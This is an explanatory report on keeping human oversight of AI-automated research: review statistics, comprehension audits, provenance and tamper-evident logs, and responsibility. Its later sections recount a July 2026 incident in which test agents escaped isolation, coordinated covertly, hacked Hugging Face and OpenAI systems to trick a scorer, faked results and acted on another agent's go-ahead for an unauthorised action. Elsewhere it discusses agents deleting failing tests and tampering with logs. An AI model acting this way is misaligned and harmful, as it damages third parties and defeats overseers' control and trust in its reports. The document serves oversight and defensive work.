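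According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automation measures whether staff understand the work. The closest figure is how often people intervene in an agent's task. But a person may intervene because she has read the code and found a mistake, or because the program crashed and she wants the agent to try again.

### Code review in open-source projects

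Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automated research produces information too fast and in too much volume for humans to oversee. Bodkin and colleagues similarly argue that people may lose track of AI output because there is too much of it, long before any of it is too difficult for an expert to understand. To see whether this is happening, they studied code review on GitHub, a site where developers propose changes to code, called pull requests. Others can review a pull request and comment on particular lines before someone merges it into the project.

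The study covers 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues identified AI-written changes by the traces that some tools leave, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. They found these traces in 17% of changes by the last quarter. The figure is a minimum for the share of AI-written changes, since many tools leave no trace. They counted 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which is usually a sign of automated submission.

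| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Signs of AI | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | about 50% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The table's review rates, which look alarming for the high-volume accounts especially, give every change equal weight, so a few very busy projects have a large influence. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each project by its number of regular contributors, the gap between changes with and without signs of AI disappeared, with both at 78% in June 2026. The rate for high-volume accounts was 44%, about the same as in early 2024, although that estimate is very uncertain. The most likely explanation is that a small number of projects now merge many automated changes with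 little review, while reviewers in most projects treat AI-written changes much like any others.

The fall in comments is more robust, and it also appears in projects that were active throughout. In June 2026, changes without signs of AI received 46% as many comments per line as changes in early 2024, and changes with signs of AI received 36% as many. Most of the fall is because changes got longer. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change without signs of AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell only from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with signs of AI also got about 1.1 comments each, but they averaged 770 lines.

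This is fairly good evidence that reviewers' attention is spread more thinly, though comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to say, an AI reviewer may have caught the small mistakes first, and the line counts include automatically generated files. The study is weaker evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, because open-source projects have different incentives and often rely on volunteers. The pressure on reviewers inside those companies may well be greater, as regular contributors in the study were submitting nearly three times as much code as in early 2024, compared with the eightfold rise at Anthropic.

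### Examining the people

Level 4 of Epoch AI's scale requires a person to approve the AI system's work, but not to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a contribution. A contribution is a unit of research work that a person or team is responsible for, such as a dataset, an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and it can include hundreds of agent runs. In the pipeline from A to E, the practice problems and the filtering could form one contribution, and whoever directed the work and accepted the result would be responsible for both.

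An audit would proceed as follows:

1. **Selection.** Auditors who already know the company's systems choose a contribution. They may choose at random, to cover every team, or because of a warning sign, such as a team that merges more code while its reviewers comment less.
2. **Preparation.** They study the code, results and records of decisions without telling the team. If they see little risk or clear signs of understanding, they can stop here and write down their reasons, but they must go through with any audit they selected at random.
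3. **Notice.** They tell the team and hold the meeting soon enough that nobody has time to catch up. If the meeting does not take place in time, the contribution goes on hold.
4. **Oral examination.** For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer. The auditors want to know what the team understood when it approved the work.
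5. **Grade.** The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect, and a single critical gap is enough for a failure. A conditional pass gives the team a deadline for closing less serious gaps.
6. **Halt.** After a failure, the company pauses the release of everything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors have confirmed that the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.
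7. **Appeal.** The team or its managers can appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team does not benefit from extra time to study. The halt normally stays in force until the board decides.

Contributors must thoroughly understand the design, the code and the research process, and know the findings and their analysis well. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do so.

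Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the standard with two fictional cases. In one, a team has built software that runs many training configurations and automatically passes on the best model. The team lead says that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. The auditor asks to see the code, which in fact keeps these runs and replaces each missing score with the median of the completed runs. Nobody in the room knows whether a run that stopped early has ever been selected. The team fails, although a reviewer had approved every change. In the other case, an engineer reran a test after a strange result, never found the cause and drew a poorly supported conclusion. That team passes despite the scientific mistake, because the audit examines understanding and the engineer can explain what happened and what remains unknown.

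This standard would catch some of the failures in the earlier sections better than others. An auditor who examined Google's training run would very likely have asked which text the penalty for shortcuts applied to, and the team would have had to check. An audit would be less likely to catch traits that a model inherits through generated data. A team could explain exactly how model A wrote its practice problems and how B filtered them, pass the audit, and still give E a bad trait. These audits therefore cannot replace tests of the model.

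### How many audits are enough?

Auditors can examine only a small part of the work. Suppose that a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, that the auditors choose *n* of them at random, and that they recognise every failure. Each audit has a chance of 1 − *f* of finding nothing, so

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits give 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90, or a 90% chance.

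Real auditors will miss some failures, for instance because a team has prepared convincing answers. If they recognise only a share *r* of failures, the chance of finding at least one in *n* audits becomes 1 − (1 − *rf*)ⁿ, where *f* is the failure rate. With *r* = 0.7 and a failure rate of 10%, auditors recognise a failure in only 7% of audits. The chance of finding at least one in 22 audits then falls from 90% to 80%, and it takes 32 audits to get back to 90%.

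| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance, all failures recognised | Audits for a 90% chance, 70% recognised | Audits for a 99% chance, all failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 32 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 65 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 328 | 459 |

A few random audits can therefore reveal that a company no longer understands much of its own research, but finding a rare gap takes many more. Two auditors who together complete two audits a week would need more than two years to complete 230. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also look for warning signs and examine the riskiest contributions first. That should find more failures, but only the random audits can show how common failures are across the company.

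An audit could find no problems by chance. The auditors might also share a blind spot, such as a new kind of training infrastructure that none of them knows well, and more audits by the same people would not help with that.

### Objections

It is unclear whether anyone can carry out comprehension audits well. The auditors must be about as expert as the people they examine, and few independent organisations have such staff. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Comprehension audits avoid part of this problem because the auditors write new questions for each contribution instead of using a fixed test. The auditors would still have to learn the company's newest systems, and Bodkin and colleagues expect them to need weeks of introduction and long engagements.

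Auditors' independence is harder to secure. An internal auditor may come under pressure to pass a contribution before a release, and an external one may depend on the company for income or access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends verification by third parties with deep access to non-public information, since many relevant details are legitimately confidential. Bodkin and colleagues also propose a review board, auditor rotation and rules against conflicts of interest. The strongest protection would be a mandatory audit in which the company cannot choose its auditor. Bodkin and colleagues concede that until such audits exist, the independence of organisations that rely on companies' voluntary cooperation is in doubt.

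Competition makes this harder. A company that stops a release because its staff cannot explain a dataset may lose weeks to a rival that doesn't require an explanation. To avoid the delay, it could weaken the standard or audit only easy contributions. Bodkin and colleagues reply that published results would expose this, that companies have their own reasons to understand what they build, and that common external requirements would remove much of the disadvantage. The appeal to companies' own reasons seems weak, because they already have those reasons and some of their staff still report losing track. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside assessors access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

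The most fundamental objection is that people may not need to understand the details if AI reviewers find faults more reliably than people do. Programmers long ago stopped reading the machine code their compilers produce, and some of Anthropic's engineers see the move to agents as a similar step. The comparison is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules and rarely makes mistakes, whereas an agent has to interpret what someone wants. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that people should have to understand the work until someone does.

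METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents, gives some support to both sides. Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators could not have read them without AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it, but they still had doubts about its answers. For now, the case for human understanding seems stronger. It will weaken if companies can show, with planted faults and other tests, that their AI reviewers catch what human experts would.

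### What a pilot could establish

No company appears to have tried comprehension audits as of early December 2026. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits at one frontier company, in which a failed audit would not yet halt anything. Two external auditors would work on it for about three months, roughly 1,000 hours in total. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours, not counting the time to introduce the auditors and set up their access. The pilot would be a small commitment for a company with hundreds of researchers.

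The pilot would show whether the company can arrange the meetings at short notice and whether two auditors who grade separately agree, with a target of 90%. It could not show whether the audits work, because finding few gaps might mean that the staff understand their research well or that the questions were too easy.

The company could help to tell these apart by also asking some volunteers to be audited on a colleague's contribution that they had only skimmed, without telling the auditors which teams were genuine. If the auditors passed three of every ten such volunteers, they would be catching about 70% of failures, and the company would know that it needed 32 audits instead of 22.

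## What must be recorded to trace a change to its source?

An oral examination works only while the people who did the work are still at the company and remember it. After that, the company depends on its audit trail, the record of who or what did each step, with which inputs and on whose approval. If a new model has a bad trait, investigators can follow the trail back to the step that probably caused it, then forward to every other model that step affected. Many of the tools for this come from software security, where companies need to know that a finished program came from the code their engineers reviewed.

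### The record of one change

One record per contribution seems a reasonable compromise, because a separate record for every command would be unreadable and one per released model would be too coarse. Comprehension audits also use the contribution as their unit. One record could then cover all of model A's practice problems and link to the hundreds of agent runs that produced them.

| What to record | Example |
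|---|---|
| The person who asked for the work and is responsible for it | An engineer on the coding team |
| The agent and the exact version of its model | Run 4,417, model A, version 3 |
| The instructions, including later changes | The system prompt and a request for 10,000 bug-fixing problems |
| The data and code that went in | 2,000 sample problems and the script that calls the model |
| Settings and computing time | The random seed and 900 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) |
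| What came out and what a filter removed | 10,000 problems, of which model B removed 1,800 |
| Approvals | Who approved which version, when, and what they looked at |
| Tests | Every attempt and its score, including failures |
| Faults that came to light later | Forty problems with wrong solutions |
| Later uses | Every dataset and model built on the problems |

The record should include the problems a filter removed, because a filter can influence a model through what it leaves out. It should also include failed tests, because otherwise a team that repeats a test until it passes would leave behind only a single good score. An approval has to name an exact version, or somebody could add to the dataset the day after its approval and the approval would still seem to cover it. Nobody can fill in the last row when the record is made, so each later record lists its own inputs, and software collects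 these references to fill it in.

For faults, Chan and colleagues recommend recording what kind of human review the work had received and how much AI systems helped with it. If an agent appears to have subverted the research, they recommend that the company assess why, including whether the agent seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

Logs capture what happened more easily than why someone wanted it. In July 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a list of stages of AI adoption and put Anthropic at the third. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this stage does not require documentation that people can understand. A short note explaining the reason, written at the time by the person responsible, would take little effort and could save investigators a lot of guessing.

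### Fingerprints for files

File names are a poor way to identify data, since anyone can change a file and keep its name. A cryptographic hash is much better. It is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file, and it works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the file is one word or a whole training dataset. For "hello" they begin with 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" with 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The chance of an accidental match among *n* files is about

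n² / 2²⁵⁷

or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴ for a trillion files.

A hash identifies only one exact file. If model B removes a single practice problem, the new file gets a completely different hash, so comparing the hashes would not reveal that the files are related. The record of B's work has to connect them by listing the hashes of the input and output files.

### Signed statements

Someone also has to vouch for that connection. A digital signature uses two matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and signs with it, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. For a training run, it could work like this:

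1. The training platform calculates the hashes of the dataset, the code and the starting weights.
2. It runs the job and calculates the hash of the new weights.
3. It writes a statement with all these hashes, the settings and the identity of whoever started the job.
4. It signs the statement with its private key.
5. Anyone who wants to use the weights later checks the signature, recalculates the hash of the weights and compares it with the one in the statement.

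Software developers call such a statement provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for rating how far others can trust it. SLSA's Build specification defines four levels for software packages, and these levels apply fairly easily to model training.

| Level | Requirement for software | What it protects against | A rough equivalent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
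| 0 | None | Nothing | Nobody keeps a record |
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps incomplete or unsigned | Honest mistakes | Agent C notes which data it used |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | The training platform writes and signs the statement |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Tampering during the build | C cannot reach the signing key or interfere with other runs |

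Provenance at SLSA level 1 is trivial to forge. Level 2 works partly by deterrence, since forgery takes a deliberate attack and employees could lose their jobs for it. That threat may not deter an agent, so when agents run the training, companies should probably aim for level 3, which relies on technical barriers instead. SLSA version 1.2 also has separate levels for source code, and the second focuses on the code's history and provenance.

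SLSA's build levels concern one step at a time, while another standard, in-toto, connects the steps. The project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and which outputs must become inputs of the next step. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A program then compares the statements with the plan, and it would catch a swapped input even if all the signatures were valid. For example, if B's statement lists an output whose hash begins with 7c41 and C's lists an input whose hash begins with 90ab, C trained on something other than what B produced.

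None of this shows that the data is any good. A dataset with a harmful side effect can have perfect provenance.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A company also has to keep its signed statements somewhere, and whoever controls that place could delete an embarrassing one. An append-only log makes this detectable. Each new entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

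where H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 3, h₃ changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who saved the latest hash will find that it no longer matches.

The company could still rewrite the entire log and recalculate all the hashes. To rule that out, it can give the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor, every day. The hash reveals practically nothing about the entries. Large logs often arrange the hashes in a tree, which makes it possible to prove that an entry is in the log without handing over the rest. The proof takes about log₂ *n* hashes for *n* entries, or about 20 for a million entries.

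An append-only log doesn't prevent false entries, and it cannot reveal an event that nobody entered.

### Which of these tools AI companies use

Google developed SLSA from an internal system that checks where code came from before running it in the company's data centres. Nvidia signs the models in its public catalogue so users can check that nobody has altered them since, but a signature does not show what data a model was trained on. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates covering model development under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. An auditor under this standard checks that management processes exist, which does not establish where a particular dataset came from.

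Anthropic and OpenAI clearly log much of what their agents do. Anthropic has published measurements of how well it oversees agents' actions on its systems, and OpenAI needed records of its agents' work to sort their tokens by research task. But a company can produce such statistics without recording which models came from which datasets. It is much less clear how far any frontier developer applies hashes, signatures and append-only logs to training data and agents' work.

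Some newer proposals are specific to AI. Chan and colleagues mention a standard for labelling AI-generated code from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job with its user, model, data and GPU-hours. One row in their example table lists a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours with its user, training script and dataset. The log is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also be very useful for tracing changes.

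### Telling agents apart

The name of a model isn't enough to identify an agent, because a company may run thousands of copies of the same model at once with different instructions. An agent also shouldn't use an engineer's account, or the log will show that the engineer deleted a file when the agent did. In Dean and Larsen's example table, some users are named people and others are access keys. If twenty agents share a key, the log doesn't show which of them acted.

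Each run of an agent needs its own identifier, which the platform issues when the run starts. The identifier points to the model version, the instructions, the tools, and the person or agent that started the run. Each run should also have its own temporary access key, so that the agent cannot easily act under another identity.

Recording what started each agent is especially important when agents start subagents. Suppose an engineer starts agent 1, which starts agents 2 and 3, and agent 3 starts agent 4. If agent 4 corrupts a dataset, investigators can follow the references from agent 4 to agent 3, then to agent 1 and the engineer. They can also find agent 2, which was not involved with the dataset but may have received the same faulty instructions from agent 1.

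### Permission lists

A log shows what an agent did, and a permission list states what it was allowed to do. Chan and colleagues propose that companies list which actions AI systems may take and what human review or approval each requires, if any. They give modifying production code, starting training runs, deploying models and accessing sensitive data as examples. A list for the pipeline from A to E might look like this:

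| Action | Default rule |
|---|---|
| Run an experiment of up to 100 GPU-hours | No approval |
| Add data to a small test model | No approval, but a person reviews a weekly sample |
| Add data to the next main model | One person approves the exact version |
| Start a training run of more than 10,000 GPU-hours | Two people approve |
| Change what a reward applies to | One person outside the team approves |
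| Change or delete log entries | Never |

Chan and colleagues consider lists of AI agents' permissions fairly easy to produce, since any company that uses agents must already decide what they can access. The listed actions must be specific enough to be informative but general enough to compare between companies. A long list doesn't prove danger, because a very reliable AI system may need less checking.

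A larger difficulty is that practice can differ from the list. Managers may grant exceptions freely, or people may approve everything without looking. The audit trail can help reveal these problems. If 300 large training runs took place and the log contains approvals for only 260, the rule has failed 40 times. If someone approved 10,000 practice problems four seconds after the request arrived, they didn't read them. Chan and colleagues advise companies to record notable exceptions alongside the default rules.

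A detailed list could also show an attacker where the controls are weakest. A public summary such as "AI systems cannot modify production code on their own" would reveal less.

### Tracing a trait back to its source

Suppose that model E claims to have fixed a bug when it hasn't in 12% of cases, compared with 3% for its predecessor. The investigators could proceed as follows:

1. **Compare the records of the two models.** The code, settings and rewards are the same, but E also trained on 16 new datasets.
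2. **Narrow down the datasets.** The investigators train one test model on eight of the new datasets and another on the other eight. Only one of the two makes more false claims, so they divide its eight datasets again. Four rounds are enough to get from 16 to one, because 2⁴ = 16. The culprit is dataset 2, the filtered practice problems.
3. **Follow the hashes.** The signed statement for dataset 2 shows that model B made it from dataset 1. The statement for dataset 1 shows that version 3 of model A wrote it.
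4. **Separate the model from its instructions.** Another model writes solutions to the same problems under the same instructions. If a test model trained on these makes no more false claims than E's predecessor, the likely source is A. If the false claims persist, the investigators should look at the instructions and the problems themselves.

Steps 1 and 3 rely on records, and steps 2 and 4 are experiments. Without records, the investigators would have had to consider everything that went into E. But records alone can't show that dataset 2 caused the trait, since E also trained on the other 15 new datasets. The experiments could also give misleading results if the test models are much smaller than E or start from a different base model.

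### Finding every other affected model

The company now needs to know where else the practice problems went. Its records contain these entries:

| Item | Made by | Made from |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, practice problems | Model A | Sample problems |
| Dataset 2, filtered problems | Model B | Dataset 1 |
| Model E | Agent C | Dataset 2 and others |
| Model F, a small coding assistant | Another team's agent | Dataset 2 |
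| Dataset 3, code reviews | Model E | Company code |
| Model G | Agent C | Dataset 3 |
| Dataset 4, maths explanations | Model A | Textbook exercises |
| Model H | Another team's agent | Dataset 4 |

A program starts with dataset 1 and looks for everything made from it, then everything made from or by those items, and so on until it finds nothing new. It finds dataset 2, models E and F, dataset 3 and finally model G. G never trained on the practice problems, but it learned from code reviews that E wrote.

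The search misses model H. If the fault is in A itself, the company has to start the search from A, which also leads to dataset 4 and H. It should also look for models that E graded, since a grader that accepts false claims of success could train another model to make them. Records therefore need to list the graders as well as the data.

Being on the list is a reason to test a model, and some of the models may turn out to be fine. A model that is missing from the list may never get the test at all. If a company records each link with probability *q*, independently of the others, a chain of *k* links is complete with probability

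qᵏ

For *q* = 0.95 and *k* = 6, this is 0.74, so a company that records 95% of its links would be unable to fully trace about a quarter of its six-link chains. Chains get longer with each generation of models trained on the previous generation's output.

### Model inventories in banks

Banks have had a simpler version of this problem for years. They use statistical models for decisions such as who gets a loan, and many keep an inventory of these models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, calls it common practice to keep comprehensive information on models in use or under development. An effective inventory contains enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all the models together.

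The part of the guidance most similar to tracing covers the combined risk of a bank's models. It warns that models may depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods, so one problem can affect several at once. A bank that discovers an error in its house-price data, for example, can look up which models use that data, much as an AI company could look up dataset 1. Banks also buy models and data from vendors who may not disclose how they made them, and the guidance recommends validating these products anyway. AI companies that buy reinforcement learning environments may likewise not know how those environments were made.

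The guidance would still be of limited use to an AI company. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although a bank's general risk management should still guide how it controls them. The guidance is also unenforceable and aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, says that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. So far, supervisors with long experience of model inventories have not described how an inventory should work for agents.

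### Too much text, and too little of the work

The records are usually easy to store. At about four bytes per token, 1,300 transcripts of two million tokens each would take about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Reading them is much harder, as METR's investigators found after the Hugging Face incident. Structured entries help because a program can follow hashes and identifiers without reading any transcripts. Old datasets and model weights take far more space, so a company may want to delete them and keep only the hashes. But a hash can only confirm that a file is the right one, so investigators cannot examine the file or retrain on it unless someone kept a copy.

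Some work never reaches the logs. OpenAI says its figures on coding agents cover "most, but not all" use, because its tools change quickly. Bodkin and colleagues note that a company can track AI use on a researcher's own machine only through voluntary reporting, internal audits, software that guesses whether AI wrote a text, or close monitoring of the machine. They add that secret projects could escape audits, but that a large one would need computing power, which companies track closely.

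A good reason to log at the level of the chips is that a training run missing from the audit trail would still appear as thousands of unexplained GPU-hours. Dean and Larsen argue that basic logging would not hold up under strong pressure to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Even 6% of a frontier company's computing power could generate a great deal of training data.

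### Secrets, personal data and altered logs

A complete audit trail would show in detail how a company builds its models, and it would contain employees' prompts and perhaps customers' data, so few outsiders should see all of it. Hashes partly solve this problem. If a company gives an auditor the hash of its log, it can later reveal selected entries and prove that they are unchanged.

Personal data is awkward in a log from which nobody can delete anything. A company can store the data elsewhere and put only its hash in the log. Before hashing the data, the company should add a long random string to it, because otherwise someone could guess a name, hash it and check for a match. If the company later deletes the data and the random string, the log remains intact but no longer reveals anything about the person.

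Agents may also try to change the records. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and temporarily shut down the service that ran containers for training. A log on the same infrastructure would have been at risk too. The log should therefore be on a separate system that agents can send entries to but cannot administer. Even then, an agent that controls the program writing the entries could send false ones. Entries from independent sources, such as the network and the chips, make this harder, because the agent would have to falsify all of them consistently.

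### Reasons that the record does not contain

A transcript often includes the agent's written reasoning. Investigators should treat this reasoning as useful but possibly incomplete evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model may leave out what influenced it, as Google's misplaced penalty showed.

A better way to find the cause is to run the agent again from a saved point and change one thing. If an agent deletes a failing test in 40 of 100 repeats, but in only 5 of 100 when a line about meeting a deadline is removed from its instructions, that line probably had a large influence. Rerunning the agent this way requires the exact model version, instructions, files and tool outputs from that moment, which is a strong reason to record them. It also requires many repeats, because the same agent often acts differently in the same situation.

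Joint effects are even harder to trace. If two of E's 16 new datasets are harmless alone but create a backdoor together, halving can fail at the first step, because the two datasets may end up in different halves and then neither test model has the backdoor. The investigators could instead train 16 test models, each without one of the datasets. The backdoor would disappear whenever either of the two was missing, so the investigators could identify both. Testing every pair separately would take 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 models.

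Leaving out one item at a time also fails when many items each contribute a little, as in the earlier example of 20 approved changes. A complete audit trail would list all 20 changes and who approved them, but it would not identify any one of them as the source of the loss.

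## Who is responsible when many people and models each did a part?

Even with a complete audit trail, a company has to decide who is responsible for the combined loss from the 20 small changes. Governments and software companies faced this problem long before AI systems did research. It became urgent in July 2026 at OpenAI, whose agents broke into another company's systems more than six weeks after OpenAI staff first saw them misbehave.

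### The problem of many hands

Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for the result. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. A minister may have had no way of knowing about a decision, and blaming everyone treats the person who pushed for it the same as the colleague who objected.

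Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He noted that officials make excuses that deny one of these conditions, such as "someone else would have done it anyway" or "I didn't know". Some of these excuses are good, but "I didn't know" is a poor one from somebody whose job was to find out.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees object that philosophers are too quick to conclude that there is a shortfall of responsibility when people act together. Often responsibility is only fragmented, which means several people are responsible for different parts of the outcome. Fragmentation better describes the 20 changes. Each approver is responsible for 0.4 points, and whoever wrote the rule is responsible for not limiting the total. The company still has a problem,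 because nobody was assigned to monitor the total.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software and identified three other barriers to accountability.

| Barrier | How it hides responsibility | An equivalent in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Many people and organisations build one system | One team writes the data, another trains the model and a contractor tests it |
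| Bugs | People accept faults as unavoidable, so nobody answers for a particular one | Staff treat reward hacking as a normal nuisance of training |
| The computer as scapegoat | People say the computer did it and stop looking for a person | A company blames a "rogue" agent |
| Ownership without liability | Companies claim the rights to software but refuse responsibility for the harm it does | A developer keeps all rights to a model and disclaims its behaviour |

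Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the public and investigators tend to blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot switched off over the Atlantic. The pilots had little practice flying by hand at that altitude and lost control. Many accounts stressed their errors more than the automation that had left them unprepared.

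Still, some evidence suggests that people do better work when they expect to answer for it. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), gave students and airline pilots simulated flight tasks with automated aids. Participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Participants reported their own sense of accountability, so part of the effect may be that careful people feel more accountable.

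### Hands that cannot answer

A model can contribute to an outcome as much as any person, but it cannot be held accountable in the same way. It has no job or money to lose, it cannot compensate a victim, and its explanation of its own reasons may be incomplete. The run that caused the damage has usually ended long before anyone asks about it, and thousands of other copies may be running by then. A company can retrain or delete the model, which may keep the harm from happening again but does not settle who should have prevented it.

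Models can also pass decisions to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that noted in its written reasoning that a planned action was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued as if it had permission. An employee who gave a colleague that go-ahead would have been answerable for it, but neither agent could answer for the decision.

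So responsibility for a model's part has to go to the people who trained it, gave it the task and the access, and had the job of watching it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can be held responsible, because a learning machine can do things its makers could neither predict nor control. This argument is strongest for behaviour nobody has seen before and much weaker for the incident at OpenAI.

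### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a program. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to each other. The agents got past this isolation, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

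Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A third model, related to Astra, took part in the later activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure.

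Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks. But they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

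The behaviour had begun months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent asked others for a file missing from its task. Staff then saw signs of trouble at least three times before the break-in at Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Date | What staff saw | Who saw it | What happened next | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
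| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | An internal team | The runs continued | 46 |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | They advised that the evaluation did not have to stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Signs that an intruder had administrator control of an internal service | Incident responders, after the service had failed | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 |

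By 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, as NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reported, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's responders back to ExploitGym. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July. It took until 29 July to find and shut down the last running version of the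 research model's family.

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. But an internal team had seen it in May, and on-call responders had traced an alert to it eight days before the incident. The people who decided on the restart apparently lacked information that others at the company had.

### What the logs showed, and what they left out

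METR could reconstruct the agents' behaviour in great detail. It had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. It could follow chains of delegation by matching messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. One coordinator agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

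METR's record had gaps. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages to their authors and estimated that its record covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Individual actions had no timestamps, so METR estimated when they happened. At least 96 transcripts contained faked results from agents testing ways to deceive the scorer, though all the fakes METR found were small and obvious. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

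GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of the transcripts for METR. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. METR could not question the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow scope for the investigation. METR did not examine the first signs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, the safeguards, or OpenAI's response and planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that nothing else important was removed without a note in the text. METR admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

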